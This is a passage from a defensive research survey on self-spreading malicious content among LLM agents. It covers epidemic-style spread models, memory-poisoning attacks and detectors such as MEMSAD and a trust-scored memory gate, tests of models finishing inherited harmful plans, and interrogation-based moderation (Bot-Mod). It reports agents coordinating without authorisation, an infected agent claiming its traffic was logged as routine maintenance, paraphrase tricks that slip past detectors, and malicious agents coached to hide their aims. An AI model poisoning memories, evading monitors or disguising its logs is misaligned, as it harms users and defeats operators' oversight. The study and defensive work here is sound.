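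The weak point in this reasoning is *k*, which could not be measured from the chain of meetings because the researchers fixed the number of meetings. The larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* measured *R* directly, by tracing each infection to the assistant that wrote the infected document. At the early values of 1.3 to 2.1, a filter would need to stop only 24% to 53% of transmissions. Nobody cleaned the assistants in those simulations, and *R* stayed low mainly because clean assistants seldom opened an infected document. The values probably somewhat understate *R* in a large network, because some of the 30 assistants in a group were already infected when the later of these early cases began to spread the content.

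*R* fell further as those simulations went on, to between 0.4 and 0.9 for assistants infected in steps 16 to 30, even though no defence was in place. It fell because fewer clean assistants were left and the assistants infected late had less time to infect others. An operator who switches on a filter mid-outbreak and then sees *R* fall could easily credit the filter with a decline that would have happened anyway.

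### A timetable for audits

An audit shortens the time during which an infected agent can spread the content, so it lowers *k*. Suppose an auditing agent checks every agent once every *T* days and detects an existing infection with probability *s*, its sensitivity. Infections begin at random moments between audits, so an infected agent waits *T*/2 days on average for its first check. Detection takes 1/*s* checks on average, which adds (1/*s* − 1) further waits of *T* days each. The mean infectious time is therefore

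*T*/2 + *T* × (1/*s* − 1) = *T* × (1/*s* − 1/2)

With a sensitivity of 0.8, this comes to 0.75 × *T*. An agent that has two meetings a day and infects half the agents it meets causes one infection a day, so *R* is also 0.75 × *T*. *R* is below one only if *T* is under about 1.3 days.

Better detection can only partly make up for infrequent audits. Even with perfect sensitivity, audits could be at most two days apart, because an agent can infect others before its first check. With a sensitivity of 0.5, audits every 16 hours would be enough. Checking twice a day at that sensitivity (*R* = 0.75) works better than checking every three days with perfect sensitivity (*R* = 1.5). But agents can be much busier than this. At ten meetings a day, an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.8 would have to check every agent about every six hours.

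Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. Auditing each of 1,000 clean agents every 1.3 days, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag seven or eight a day.

The calculation assumes that agents start spreading the content as soon as they are infected, meet mostly clean agents at a steady rate, and stop spreading it the moment an audit flags them. Its most doubtful assumption is that successive audits are independent, so that an infection missed on Monday has the same 80% chance of detection on Tuesday. An auditor could also reach 80% by always detecting four of five equally common kinds of infection and never detecting the fifth. The fifth kind would then keep spreading however often the audit was repeated.

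*AgentWorm* (2026) studies attacks that pass between agents through group messages and altered configuration files, and projects how they spread when cleaned agents can be reinfected. The projection assumes that each infected agent has five contacts per cycle of interaction. It takes the chance of infection from the paper's attack tests, which ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model, so each infected agent at first causes between 2 and 4.2 new infections per cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, *R* is between 21 and 32, and even with the most resistant model the infection settles at about 95% of the network.

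Those numbers are far above the ones measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Much of the difference comes from the projection's high assumed contact rate of five infectious conversations per cycle. An agent that infects two others within a cycle has more than replaced itself before an audit at the end of the cycle can clean it. Under the projection's assumptions, owners would have to clean agents before the cycle ends, reduce their contacts or lower the chance of infection.

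### Separate terms for starting, spreading and recovering

The models so far start with an agent that is already infected. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (September 2026) adds a term for how the outbreak begins. Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab wrote it in response to incidents in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through message boards without authorisation. They model the spread of an unsafe plan, such as obtaining restricted answers instead of solving the task. The plan need not contain a request to pass it on, so this category is broader than memetic trojans, but the same mathematics applies.

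The model tracks sessions of work. At each decision, a clean session has a small probability of turning unsafe by itself. It may also receive an unsafe plan from another session and adopt it. An unsafe session recovers if it corrects itself or if someone isolates or resets it, but recovery gives no lasting immunity.

An outbreak can start when a single session goes wrong, which is likely to happen over many decisions even if it is rare in any one. If the chance is one in a million per decision and the decisions are independent, a network that makes a million decisions has a 63% chance of at least one such start. Safer models would make starts rarer, but that alone would not change how far an outbreak spreads once it has begun, because *R* depends on contact, adoption and recovery.

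When *R* is below one, the number of affected sessions still depends on both rates. Each start leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) affected sessions, counting the first. That is 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. A defence that brings *R* only just below one may therefore leave a steady stream of small outbreaks.

Wu and colleagues replace the single *R* with a transmission matrix for networks with several types of agent. Each entry is the average number of type *b* agents that one infected type *a* agent infects. This equals the rate at which type *a* sends material to type *b*, divided by the rate at which type *a* recovers, times the chance that type *b* adopts what it receives. The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Infections multiply by this factor each generation once the mix of types among infected agents is stable. With only one type of agent, the reproduction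 number is *k* × *p*.

A made-up example shows why the matrix is useful. Suppose half the agents in a network run a model that becomes infected in 50% of meetings with an infected agent, the other half run a model that becomes infected in 5%, and every infected agent meets ten others. If the two halves mix freely, *R* is 2.75. If nine in ten meetings are between agents running the same model, *R* is about 4.5, because the outbreak can spread almost entirely within the more vulnerable half. A defender who measured only the network's average chance of infection would make the filter too weak.

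Wu and colleagues did not estimate this matrix for any network. They measured one input to it, the chance that an agent continues an unsafe plan it has been handed. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios in areas such as incident response, refunds and medical communication. In each, a version of Qwen with weakened refusals started a harmful task and stopped just before the harmful action. The researchers gave this unfinished work to another model as if it were that model's own history, and told it only to continue. For comparison, they gave each model a legitimate task and a direct request for the same harm. A log that the agent couldn't alter recorded whether it carried out the harmful action.

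| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting the unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that behaves well on its own tasks, and often refuses harmful requests, may still finish harmful work that appears to be under way. When Wu and colleagues cut short the history of the inherited work, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm, though mostly because it timed out or left the task unresolved. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history still contained a complete command, and in none of the 38 where the history broke off in ordinary text or reasoning. A network might therefore be safer if it stripped pending commands from work that one agent hands to another, although Wu and colleagues didn't test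 that.

These rates are weak evidence about *p*, because the benchmark covers a single hand-over, with each scenario run once, and does not measure whether the recipient passed the plan on. Real agents also seldom receive another agent's work as their own history. The "normal" column is weak evidence too, because no harm in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. If *p* did fall in the same range as these rates, 0.40 to 0.95, an unsafe session would need to hand its work to only two or three others for *R* to exceed one, but Wu and colleagues warn against estimating a reproduction number from a one-step test.

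They also looked for unplanned contacts. In mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, two supposedly separate runs with default settings could exchange data over a shared network. Disabling the receiver's network stopped this. An owner who counts only the messages agents are meant to send will underestimate *k*.

Wu and colleagues propose defences that correspond to the terms of their model. Developers would train agents to reject inherited plans and to correct themselves, operators would close unintended channels, and monitors would trigger quarantine so that affected sessions recover sooner. They say their experiments do not establish whether any of these defences work, and they call for matched runs with training alone, isolation alone, both and neither.

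### Where the disease analogy fails

Documents are probably the biggest difference, since they stay infectious after someone has cleaned the agent that wrote them. Audits that clean agents but leave their documents in place will achieve less than the formula above suggests. In one of the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections came from it directly or indirectly. In another run, the infections descending from one starting document paused for 23 steps and then resumed, so a quiet period doesn't show that an outbreak is over.

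If agents can be reinfected, an outbreak doesn't die out on its own. In an evenly mixed network with an *R* of 5, it levels off with about 80% of agents infected at any time. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once much of a network is infected, owners would have to reset most of the infected agents at about the same time, or the content would reinfect the clean ones. They make an exception for a reset that also protects the agent, as their warning paragraph did. A clean-up should therefore add the protection during the reset, so that the agent joins the recovered group instead of becoming susceptible again.

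Contacts between agents are also very uneven. In the 30-assistant simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. The three largest spreaders, with 19, 16 and 12 direct infections, were each the most widely read assistant in their run. Unevenness raises *R* when the agents that meet the most others are also the most likely to catch the content. Suppose 90 agents meet 5 others each and 10 agents meet 55. The average is still 10, but with a *p* of 0.5, *R* is about 16 instead of 5, and a filter applied evenly would have to stop 94% of transmissions to bring *R* below 1. Perfectly protecting only the 10 busy agents would bring *R* down to about 1.1. Uneven contacts therefore favour targeted defences over uniform ones, provided that the defender knows which agents are busy.

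That may be hard to tell in advance. Across the smaller settings in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, neither the density of the sharing network nor the number of readers per document predicted how far the content spread, with all four models pooled. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, settings with similar workloads could end with anywhere from none to all of the assistants infected.

Multiplying *k* by *p* also treats each meeting as a separate chance of infection. Some ideas spread among people only when several acquaintances already hold them. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) studies a rule under which a member of a network adopts something once the infected share of its neighbours passes a threshold. If agents behaved like that, *k* × *p* would overstate the danger from one infected agent in a large network and understate the danger in a small team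 where several agents already agree. The evidence so far points toward ordinary contagion, in which one exposure can be enough, at least for documents. In the larger simulations, 90% of the assistants that caught the goal from another assistant's document or had no traced source had read no document known to be infected before the one that infected them. Ideas could spread differently through public posts, where agents can see how many others have joined in.

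People vary in their resistance to a disease, but copies of one model share their weaknesses, so content that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others. An average *p* taken over several models is therefore too low for a network that runs only the most vulnerable one and too high for a mixed network whose other models resist. Shared weaknesses can also reduce sensitivity, because an auditing agent built on the same model as the agent it inspects may be susceptible to the same content and would then miss it at every audit.

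The effect of mutation is less clear. Paraphrase and omission tend to weaken content at each hop, so a *p* measured at the first hop can overstate how far the content will spread. Selection has the opposite effect, because the versions that spread best make up more of what later agents receive, as the 20-hop runs in *Mind Viruses* suggested. The measured *p* is probably about right or a little high for a short outbreak, but it may be too low for a long one.

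These targets are all too low if the attacker adapts, because an attacker can keep trying new wording against a filter until something passes. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for content that would spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants produced a second hop in only about a tenth of runs after about 570 trials. The rate then stayed near zero for about another 1,500 trials before it climbed. A defender who measured *p* during that stretch would have concluded that no filter was needed.

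## Screening messages, posts and memory entries

An infected agent can't switch off a moderation layer on a server it has no access to, though it can overwrite a warning in its own identity file. One such filter can also cover every agent on a network, including those whose owners added no warning. But the filter has to judge an item mostly from its text. In tests so far, filters did well against crude content and much worse against content that reads like an ordinary preference or request.

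### Where a filter can sit

An operator can place a filter wherever text passes from one agent to another, or from one session to the next:

- Before delivery, it checks a direct message on its way to the recipient. It has to be fast, because the recipient may need the message to carry on working.
- Before publication, it checks a post. One check then protects every reader, so the operator can afford a slower one.
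- Before reading, it checks a document, email or web page that an agent is about to open.
- Before a memory write, it checks what the agent is about to store. This is the last chance to keep content from outlasting the session.
- At retrieval, it checks stored entries before the software adds them to the agent's context.

The check before storage matters because a stored entry can be retrieved and do harm many times. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, considers a planted entry that comes up in 14% of memory searches. If an agent makes five independent searches per session, the chance that the entry comes up at least once in four sessions is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%. A check at retrieval lets the operator catch old entries using rules written after those entries were stored.

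Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Memory* that agents don't always write their own memories. In some systems, a separate memory manager goes through the conversation afterwards and saves notes for the agent. If the filter that checks entries before storage were attached to the agent's own save command, it would never run in such a system, so the operator has to attach it to the memory store.

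### Blocking, holding, labelling and rewriting

Blocking an item is the simplest response, but every mistaken block loses a harmless item. Quarantine is gentler because the operator can still release the item after a person or a slower model has reviewed it, or after someone has questioned the agent that wrote it. Delay alone doesn't lower the reproduction number *R*, since each infected agent still infects as many others, only later. Delay helps if someone uses the time, for instance to identify the content and withdraw the copies still being held.

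Labelling text as untrusted still leaves the agent to decide what to do with it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested labelling with documents that tried to plant false memories about the user, such as a preference for one brand of drink or a wish to have all exported files uploaded to a certain address. The memories included no instruction to pass them on, so the results are relevant to the hidden behaviour that a memetic trojan might carry, but not to its spread. The researchers labelled all outside text as untrusted and added a strict reminder that the assistant must form no memories from it. They then developed new malicious text that took the label and reminder into account.

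| Model | Memories planted, no defence | With labels | With labels, after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

The same label protected four models almost completely, but protected GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro only weakly. An operator whose network includes many owners' agents can't rely on labels, because the operator doesn't choose the models. But labels don't need a detector, since the software only has to track where a text came from, not judge whether it is malicious.

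Rewriting removes wording that an attacker has tuned. Mem0, a memory program, has a language model restate each item before storing it. Gowda planted entries built around a trigger phrase, and searches that included the phrase returned them every time from a plain store but never from Mem0. Men and colleagues had seen their added string weaken similarly when a model restated it. But rewriting preserves an entry's meaning, so false claims can survive. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate manager write the memories, the false preferences still entered memory 75% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 86% of the time with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Rewriting is also slow, at about three seconds per entry in Mem0.

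A filter can also cut only the malicious passage from a document and let the rest through. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model scan each document for such a passage and try to remove it before the assistant read the document. The best scanner, running Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. That score doesn't measure how many false memories would still get in.

### A memory gate with a trust score

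Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, screen entries to a memory that many people share. Their agent answers hospital staff's questions about patient records by writing code that queries a database. It saves the questions and answers and later looks up similar ones as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user whose questions include a false note that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. If the note gets into memory, a doctor who asks about the first patient may receive the second patient's data.

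The gate works in stages:

1. Quick rules search the question for suspicious phrases, such as "ignore previous", and for odd control characters.
2. If the rules don't settle the matter, a language model classifies the question. The system skips any question that either check rates as high-risk.
3. The agent answers the remaining questions. Further checks look for dangerous operations in its code and ask whether the code is relevant to the question.
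4. The results feed into a trust score between 0 and 1. The system adjusts the score by comparing the answer with the known correct one, by searching for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another and, optionally, by running the code again in isolation.
5. The system stores the entry only if its score is high enough and it has failed no critical check.

When retrieving entries, the system lowers the scores of older ones, ignores any that fall below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust.

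Sunil and colleagues sent 101 poisoned questions through the gate in each of two runs. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate entries reached the storage decision. None scored above 0.4, and the gate rejected them all. Only two of the 23 came from poisoned questions, probably because the earlier stages had stopped most of the others. The memory stayed clean because the gate let nothing in, and the researchers acknowledge that it rejected harmless entries too.

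With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gate stored 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. Every stored entry had a perfect score of 1.0 and every rejected one scored between 0.28 and 0.40, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have given the same result, and the check at retrieval would have let all 54 through. The researchers don't say how many of the 69 rejected candidates were poisoned. If each poisoned question produced one candidate, the gate rejected 47 of 101 poisoned entries (47%) and 22 of 50 harmless ones (44%), so it would hardly have told the two apart.

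This failure shows the risk of using a moderating model that reads the hostile text. In each run, the same model served as both agent and guard, so wording that persuaded the agent was likely to persuade the guard too. Sunil and colleagues blame persuasive justifications in the poisoned questions, which may explain why the model trusted them. But the 54 entries also contained a marker word that the quick rules were meant to catch, and persuasion can't explain why a keyword search missed it.

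A partial answer is to run the moderator on a different model and give it no tools or memory, so that it can only return a verdict. An item that fools this moderator gets through, but it can't make the moderator spread it. Another approach uses a model's internal activity instead of its stated opinion. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity as models read documents. Given a random pair of documents, one malicious and one clean, the best classifier for each model ranked the malicious one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an owner who rents a model through a company's service doesn't have.

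Two other features of the trust score would work less well against self-spreading content outside the laboratory. Comparison with a known correct answer is possible only in tests, because the answers to real users' questions aren't known in advance. Lowering the scores of old entries does little against content that keeps spreading, because each new infection writes a new entry with a new score.

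Legitimate entries in memory also helped protect the agent from the false note. With an empty memory and no gate, the note misled GPT-4o-mini in 62% of trials. With six legitimate entries already in memory, two of them about the same patient, it did so in under 7%, because the search tended to return those entries instead. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, so operators can reduce the risk by limiting how many entries each search returns. This protection is fragile because content that spreads through a network may add many copies of itself to a memory and crowd out the legitimate entries.

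### Scoring entries by what they resemble

Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, flags memory entries that resemble users' questions unusually closely, rather than looking for malicious content. A planted entry does nothing until a search of the memory returns it, so the attacker has to make it resemble those questions.

It first uses an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists ranges from −1 to 1. MEMSAD compares each new entry with a store of recent questions and computes

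score = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent question) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them)

It also scores a set of entries known to be harmless and takes the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of those scores. It rejects any new entry that scores above *μ* + *κσ*, where the operator chooses *κ*. A lower *κ* makes the filter stricter. For example, if harmless entries average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the cut-off is 0.47 when *κ* is 2 and 0.41 when *κ* is 1.

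The guarantee depends on the memory search ranking entries by the same kind of similarity. If MEMSAD used only the highest similarity, any gradual change that made an entry look less suspicious would also make it less likely to come up in a search. The average in the second half of the score helps against entries aimed at many questions at once, but with it, this link holds only if the two halves don't conflict too strongly. Gowda found that they didn't for the six encoders tested.

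Gowda also derives a condition under which detection is certain. The planted entry has to be closer to the targeted question than the closest harmless entry is, by a margin that depends on *κσ* and on the error in estimating the cut-off. This assumes that the targeted question is among the recent ones and isn't unusual, and that nobody has manipulated the history of questions. The proof also requires the closest harmless entry to score about as high as the general cut-off, which can fail for rarely asked questions. Suppose the cut-off is 0.47, the closest harmless entry to some rare question scores 0.1, and a planted entry scores 0.4. The planted entry is closer by a wide margin, but MEMSAD would let it in because its score is below the cut-off.

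More importantly, the reasoning applies only to memories that an agent searches. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md and SOUL.md into the system prompt without a search, so an attacker has no reason to make content in those files similar to anyone's questions.

Paraphrase is a problem even in searchable memories. MEMSAD's guarantee covers gradual changes in the encoder's numbers, but people and models change text a word at a time. Encoders trained to recognise paraphrases give nearly the same numbers to a sentence and a version with synonyms swapped in. In Gowda's tests, replacing a few words got 80% to 100% of planted entries past MEMSAD, and searches still returned them as often. An extended version, MEMSAD+, also compares short sequences of letters with those in ordinary entries. It caught 40% of the reworded entries from the hardest attack to detect, while MEMSAD caught none.

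### Twenty agents with a shared memory

Gowda also simulated spread among 20 agents that shared a memory of 200 harmless entries and 5 planted ones. Whenever an agent retrieved a planted entry, it had a 30% chance of storing a new copy. Each simulation lasted 30 steps, and Gowda ran every condition with five random seeds. The stricter setting, a *κ* of 1.0, stood in for several combined filters that the simulation didn't include.

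| Setting | Agents reached | Average step by which half were reached | New copies stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 5 | 23 |
| MEMSAD, *κ* = 2.0 | 100% | 5 | 18 |
| Stricter setting, *κ* = 1.0 | 0% | never | 0 |

The looser setting reduced the number of copies by about a fifth without slowing the spread. It let in four of the five planted entries, and the stricter setting let in three. Those three apparently never came up in a search, so a single entry seems to have made the difference between reaching every agent and reaching none. All five seeds used the same stored entries and varied only the questions that agents asked, so they aren't five separate tests of the filter. An agent counted as reached if it retrieved a planted entry, which doesn't show whether it would have adopted the entry.

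Gowda doesn't report how many harmless entries the stricter setting rejected in the simulation. The closest figure comes from a separate test on a memory of the same size, where a *κ* of 1.0 flagged 10% of harmless entries and a *κ* of 2.0 flagged none. At the 10% rate, an agent that saves 50 harmless notes a day would lose five. These would tend to be the most useful ones, because MEMSAD rejects the entries that most resemble what users ask about.

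Even the looser setting can flag many harmless entries if the recent questions don't match the agent's work. On a memory of 1,000 entries at a *κ* of 2.0, MEMSAD flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries with well-matched questions, 37% when only half the questions matched, and over 95% when the questions were random. The 9% to 14% figure is hard to reconcile with another of Gowda's tests, in which the same setting flagged none of 1,000 harmless entries in any of 20 trials. For an agent whose tasks change from week to week, the rate would probably be closer to 37%.

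The stricter setting stood for a combination of checks that rejects an entry if MEMSAD or either of two others flags it. One of these compares the entry with 16 sample questions. The other looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the software adds to every legitimate entry when writing it. Gowda reports that the combination caught every planted entry, but gives conflicting figures for how many harmless entries it flagged. One figure is zero, which can't be right if the sample questions alone flagged 1%, as Gowda also reports. Another puts the total at up to 4%. The watermark is a poor fit for self-spreading ideas because an infected agent saves the idea through its own memory software, which would mark it as legitimate.

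Another option is to have a language model read each entry. In Gowda's tests, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified all 20 planted and 50 harmless entries for each of three attacks, but it took about 1.2 seconds per entry, compared with about a millisecond for MEMSAD. The planted entries contained blatant commands to override safety checks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the model would catch subtler content. A true false-alarm rate of about 6% is also compatible with seeing no false alarms in 50 harmless entries.

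Gowda suggests running MEMSAD on everything and sending only borderline entries to the model. If the strict setting sent 10% of harmless entries to the model instead of rejecting them, the average delay would be about 0.12 seconds and most of them would be kept. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the model would never examine the entries that MEMSAD passes, which in the simulation included three of the five planted ones.

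### Recognising content by its style

Virus scanners look for signatures, stretches of code known from earlier infections. The content that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred seems to have something similar, because much of it is written in a peculiar style, with repeated references to resonance and echoes, demands presented as a protocol, and claims that agents carry a memory that must persist.

To find out where the style came from, the researchers asked Kimi K2.5, the model that had done the rewriting, for ten new texts on each idea and action. None of these texts had been selected for how well they spread. Another model, Claude, then checked them and the successful bred texts for six themes.

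| Theme | Newly written | Bred for spread |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and establishing order | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness, persistence or continuity | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical claims | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" that must align | 86% | 79% |
| An inevitable convergence or unity | 50% | 14% |

Selection mostly didn't make these themes clearly more common, as it should have if they were what made content spread, and convergence became much rarer. Most other models the researchers tried produced similar themes, though Llama 3.3 did not. The style therefore mostly reflects how language models write when asked for an idea that spreads.

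The themes seem to help content spread somewhat. When the researchers had a model rewrite content with a harmful message to remove them, it spread less well on average. But one text spread better after the rewrite, and some content bred from scratch without the themes also spread well. A filter for the style would catch an attacker who used a model's first draft, and might force a more careful attacker to settle for content that spreads less well. It wouldn't stop an attacker who asked for a plainer style and kept testing.

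Such a filter could also raise many false alarms. "Protocol", "node" and "persistence" are common words in software work, and models left to talk to themselves sometimes start discussing consciousness and resonance without asking anyone to spread these ideas. The counts in the table cover only content written to spread, so they don't measure the false-positive rate.

The style can also fade over several hops. In one chain, a message about the superiority of artificial minds gradually merged with OpenClaw's default persona. By the late hops, an agent was introducing itself as resourceful and direct and offering to write monitoring scripts. A filter tuned to the first message would probably have missed the later message.

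An operator can instead look for requests to save a text and send it on, especially demands to copy it exactly. Exact copying also means that once someone has identified one infected message, a filter can search for others that share long passages with it.

### Legitimate requests, split content and hidden bias

A filter can mistake a legitimate request to pass something on for a memetic trojan, just as a warned agent can. The memory classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* made similar mistakes with legitimate instructions, but far fewer once the researchers asked it whether an instruction came from someone other than the user. In a network, that question would need to be broader, since colleagues' agents may have good reason to give instructions. An operator could keep a record of which agents may change which procedures, and hold any other request to change a procedure for approval. The record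 wouldn't help if an agent entitled to change a procedure was infected.

A sender can also spread content over several messages that each look harmless. The attack that Sunil and colleagues studied partly does this, leading the agent toward the false note over a series of questions. A filter that checks messages one at a time can't detect this. It could check each new message together with the previous 20, but it would then process every message 21 times. Checking memory writes would take less computing, and the pieces have to come together there for the content to survive the session. Checking the whole memory file after each change, not only the new line, would also cover content that an agent saves in parts.

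Neither approach helps with a bias that has no visible sign, like the one Weckbecker and colleagues passed along through talk of numbers. The operator could still make such a bias harder to pass on by limiting what agents can send. For example, a loans agent and an insurer's agent could exchange a form with fields only for the object, its value and the dates. That would suit routine transactions, but agents that write software together or debate a plan need free text, so they would remain exposed.

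## Agents that audit other agents

An auditing agent can examine the agent that produced a message or memory entry, while a filter judges only the text. The auditor can read that agent's files, check its past actions, question it or, with access to the model itself, examine the model's internal activity. These audits need different kinds of access, and each misses infections that another would find.

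### Four things to examine

| What the auditor examines | Access it needs | Infections it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Files and memory | Permission to read the agent's storage | Content in documents kept elsewhere, or content that looks like ordinary policy |
| The record of actions | Logs that the agent can't change | Content that the agent has saved but not acted on |
| Answers to questions | A way to send the agent messages | Agents that hide their aims, or that have no reason to mention the content |
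| Internal activations | The model's weights, on a machine the auditor controls | Infections unlike the ones used to build the test |

An outside auditor can usually only ask an agent questions. The operator of a site like Moltbook can message any agent that posts there but can't read the agent's files, which are on its owner's machine. If the owner rents a model through a company's service, only the company can see the model's activations.

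Logs are useful only if the agent can't edit them. Papadopoulos and colleagues infected coding teams with the idea of rule by AI systems, and an agent in one team noted in its memory file that its extra traffic was recorded in the audit logs as routine maintenance. That may have been role-play, but an agent with command-line access could actually try to alter its logs.

In *The Agentic Kill Chain*, Piccardo, Italiano and Martino propose "context auditing", which checks the integrity of what an agent takes in. This could find a malicious document before the agent saves anything from it. The proposal is part of a conceptual framework, which they illustrate with a financial fraud scenario.

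### Files and answers can disagree

Researchers who study infection, like auditors, have to decide which agents are infected. In the coding teams, the software warned each agent at the end that its context was about to be wiped and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered to it. A language model scored the memory files from 0 to 3 using guidelines for each idea, and gave a 3 only if the file clearly advocated the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues also considered judging the whole transcript and questioning agents afterwards, but found these measures noisy. One likely reason is that an agent can discuss an idea at length without adopting it.

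They preferred the memory file partly because it works as a hidden scratchpad, which makes it more likely to show an agent's real goals. That advantage could shrink once agents expect an auditor to read the file.

To test for ideologies in the chain of meetings, the researchers questioned the agents. Each agent first had a turn to look through its files, then received what looked like a normal request, such as a user asking for tips on shutting down outdated agents. One agent infected with concern for AI welfare answered that it was the wrong mind to ask. A language model scored each answer 0 for no sign of the ideology, 1 for mild signs and 2 for a clear display.

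The two measures diverged as content moved down the chain. Where content bred for the coding team kept spreading after losing its ideology, the scores from the questions stayed low and tended to fall. An auditor who asked only about the ideology would have cleared many agents that were still spreading something. Searching an agent's files for instructions to pass something on is a better way to find out whether it is infectious.

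Questioning agents works better than reading their text when the content leaves no visible trace there. Weckbecker and colleagues, for example, found a hidden bias by asking agents for their favourite animal. An auditor could use similar questions to test for a bias it already suspects, but it would need unaffected agents for comparison.

### How Bot-Mod questions an agent

*Moltbook Moderation* (Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a moderator for social networks of agents that only needs to be able to message the agents. It is designed for agents whose posts look harmless but serve a hidden aim. Bot-Mod considers four malicious intents (extracting sensitive information, pushing a narrative, covert promotion and spam) as well as honest participation.

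An interrogation works like this:

1. The moderator, a small language model, reads the post or comment and gives each intent a starting probability.
2. It asks the agent a question and collects the answer.
3. For each intent, the software tells the moderator model to play an agent with that intent, and computes how probable the real answer would then be.
4. It raises the probability of the intents that make the answer more likely than usual and lowers the others.
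5. It stops when the malicious intents together, or the honest one, reach 98%, or after three questions. It flags the agent if the malicious intents add up to at least half.

The update in the fourth step is

new probability of intent *t* ∝ old probability × exp(*β* × (*L*(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)))

Here *L*(*t*) is the average log-probability per token of the answer if the agent had intent *t*, and *μ*(*t*) is the typical value for that kind of question. The researchers' fitted value of *β*, which sets how much weight an answer gets, was 15.4. Suppose there are only two intents, and the moderator starts out 30% sure that an agent is malicious. An answer that fits the malicious intent better by 0.05 per token multiplies the odds by about 2.2, raising the probability to 48%. A second such answer raises it to 67%.

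In an earlier version, the moderator wrote its own questions to test its current best guess. The later version draws on a bank of twelve, four for each of three interviewing techniques:

- an unexpected question about how the agent went about its work, such as how it chose where to post
- a request for details that someone could check, such as links it has shared
- a confident claim about the agent's true purpose, which the agent is invited to correct

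Every agent gets one question of each kind unless the moderator stops early. The software picks each question at random from its kind, so agents can't prepare for it. The first and third kinds accounted for most of the effect, and leaving out the request for details made no clear difference.

### What Bot-Mod detected

To test the system, Al-Lawati and colleagues had GPT-5 write personas that matched real Moltbook communities and had hidden intents. Another model checked that each persona fitted its intent. Three small models then played the personas, which included instructions for the malicious agents to hide their aims. The tests covered 1,890 posts and comments from the communities used to set up the system and 2,196 from six new communities. In each set, a little under half came from malicious agents.

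The researchers also had a language model read the same questions and answers and give its opinion. Finally, they repeated the interrogations after telling the malicious agents to act harmless if a moderator questioned them.

| Method | Communities | Malicious agents detected | Detected when told to act harmless | Clean agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the post or comment only | Familiar | 50% | not applicable | 6% |
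| Bot-Mod | Familiar | 67% | 71% | 9% |
| Model's opinion of the answers | Familiar | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| Reading the post or comment only | New | 54% | not applicable | 9% |
| Bot-Mod | New | 58% | 63% | 7% |
| Model's opinion of the answers | New | 70% | 57% | 15% |

Questioning improved detection, but by less than the first rows indicate, because Bot-Mod also raised more false alarms in familiar communities. With its threshold set to match the false-positive rate of reading alone, Bot-Mod detected 60% of malicious agents in those communities, compared with 50% for reading alone. In new communities, the figures at matched false-positive rates were 66% and 54%.

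A false-positive rate of 9% is high for a real network, where malicious agents should be much rarer than in the tests. If 1% of agents were malicious, only about 7% of the agents Bot-Mod flagged would be malicious. A flag would therefore justify a closer look but not a ban. Verdicts deserve more trust when the moderator is very confident. It reached 98% confidence in about a fifth of cases, and 93% of those verdicts were correct, compared with about three quarters of the rest.

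The instruction to act harmless backfired. Al-Lawati and colleagues explain that an agent that suddenly insists on its innocence sounds less like a genuine participant, so its answers become less probable under the honest intent. The model that gave its opinion accepted the same claims and missed more agents. But one added sentence is a mild form of resistance, and an agent coached to answer like an ordinary participant might be much harder to detect. The researchers leave stronger, deliberately misaligned agents to future work.

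None of the personas was infected with self-spreading content, so these rates don't carry over to memetic trojans. Bot-Mod also has to assign every agent one of its five intents. An agent that has sincerely adopted a custom and wants to share it might be classified as an honest participant or as one pushing a narrative.

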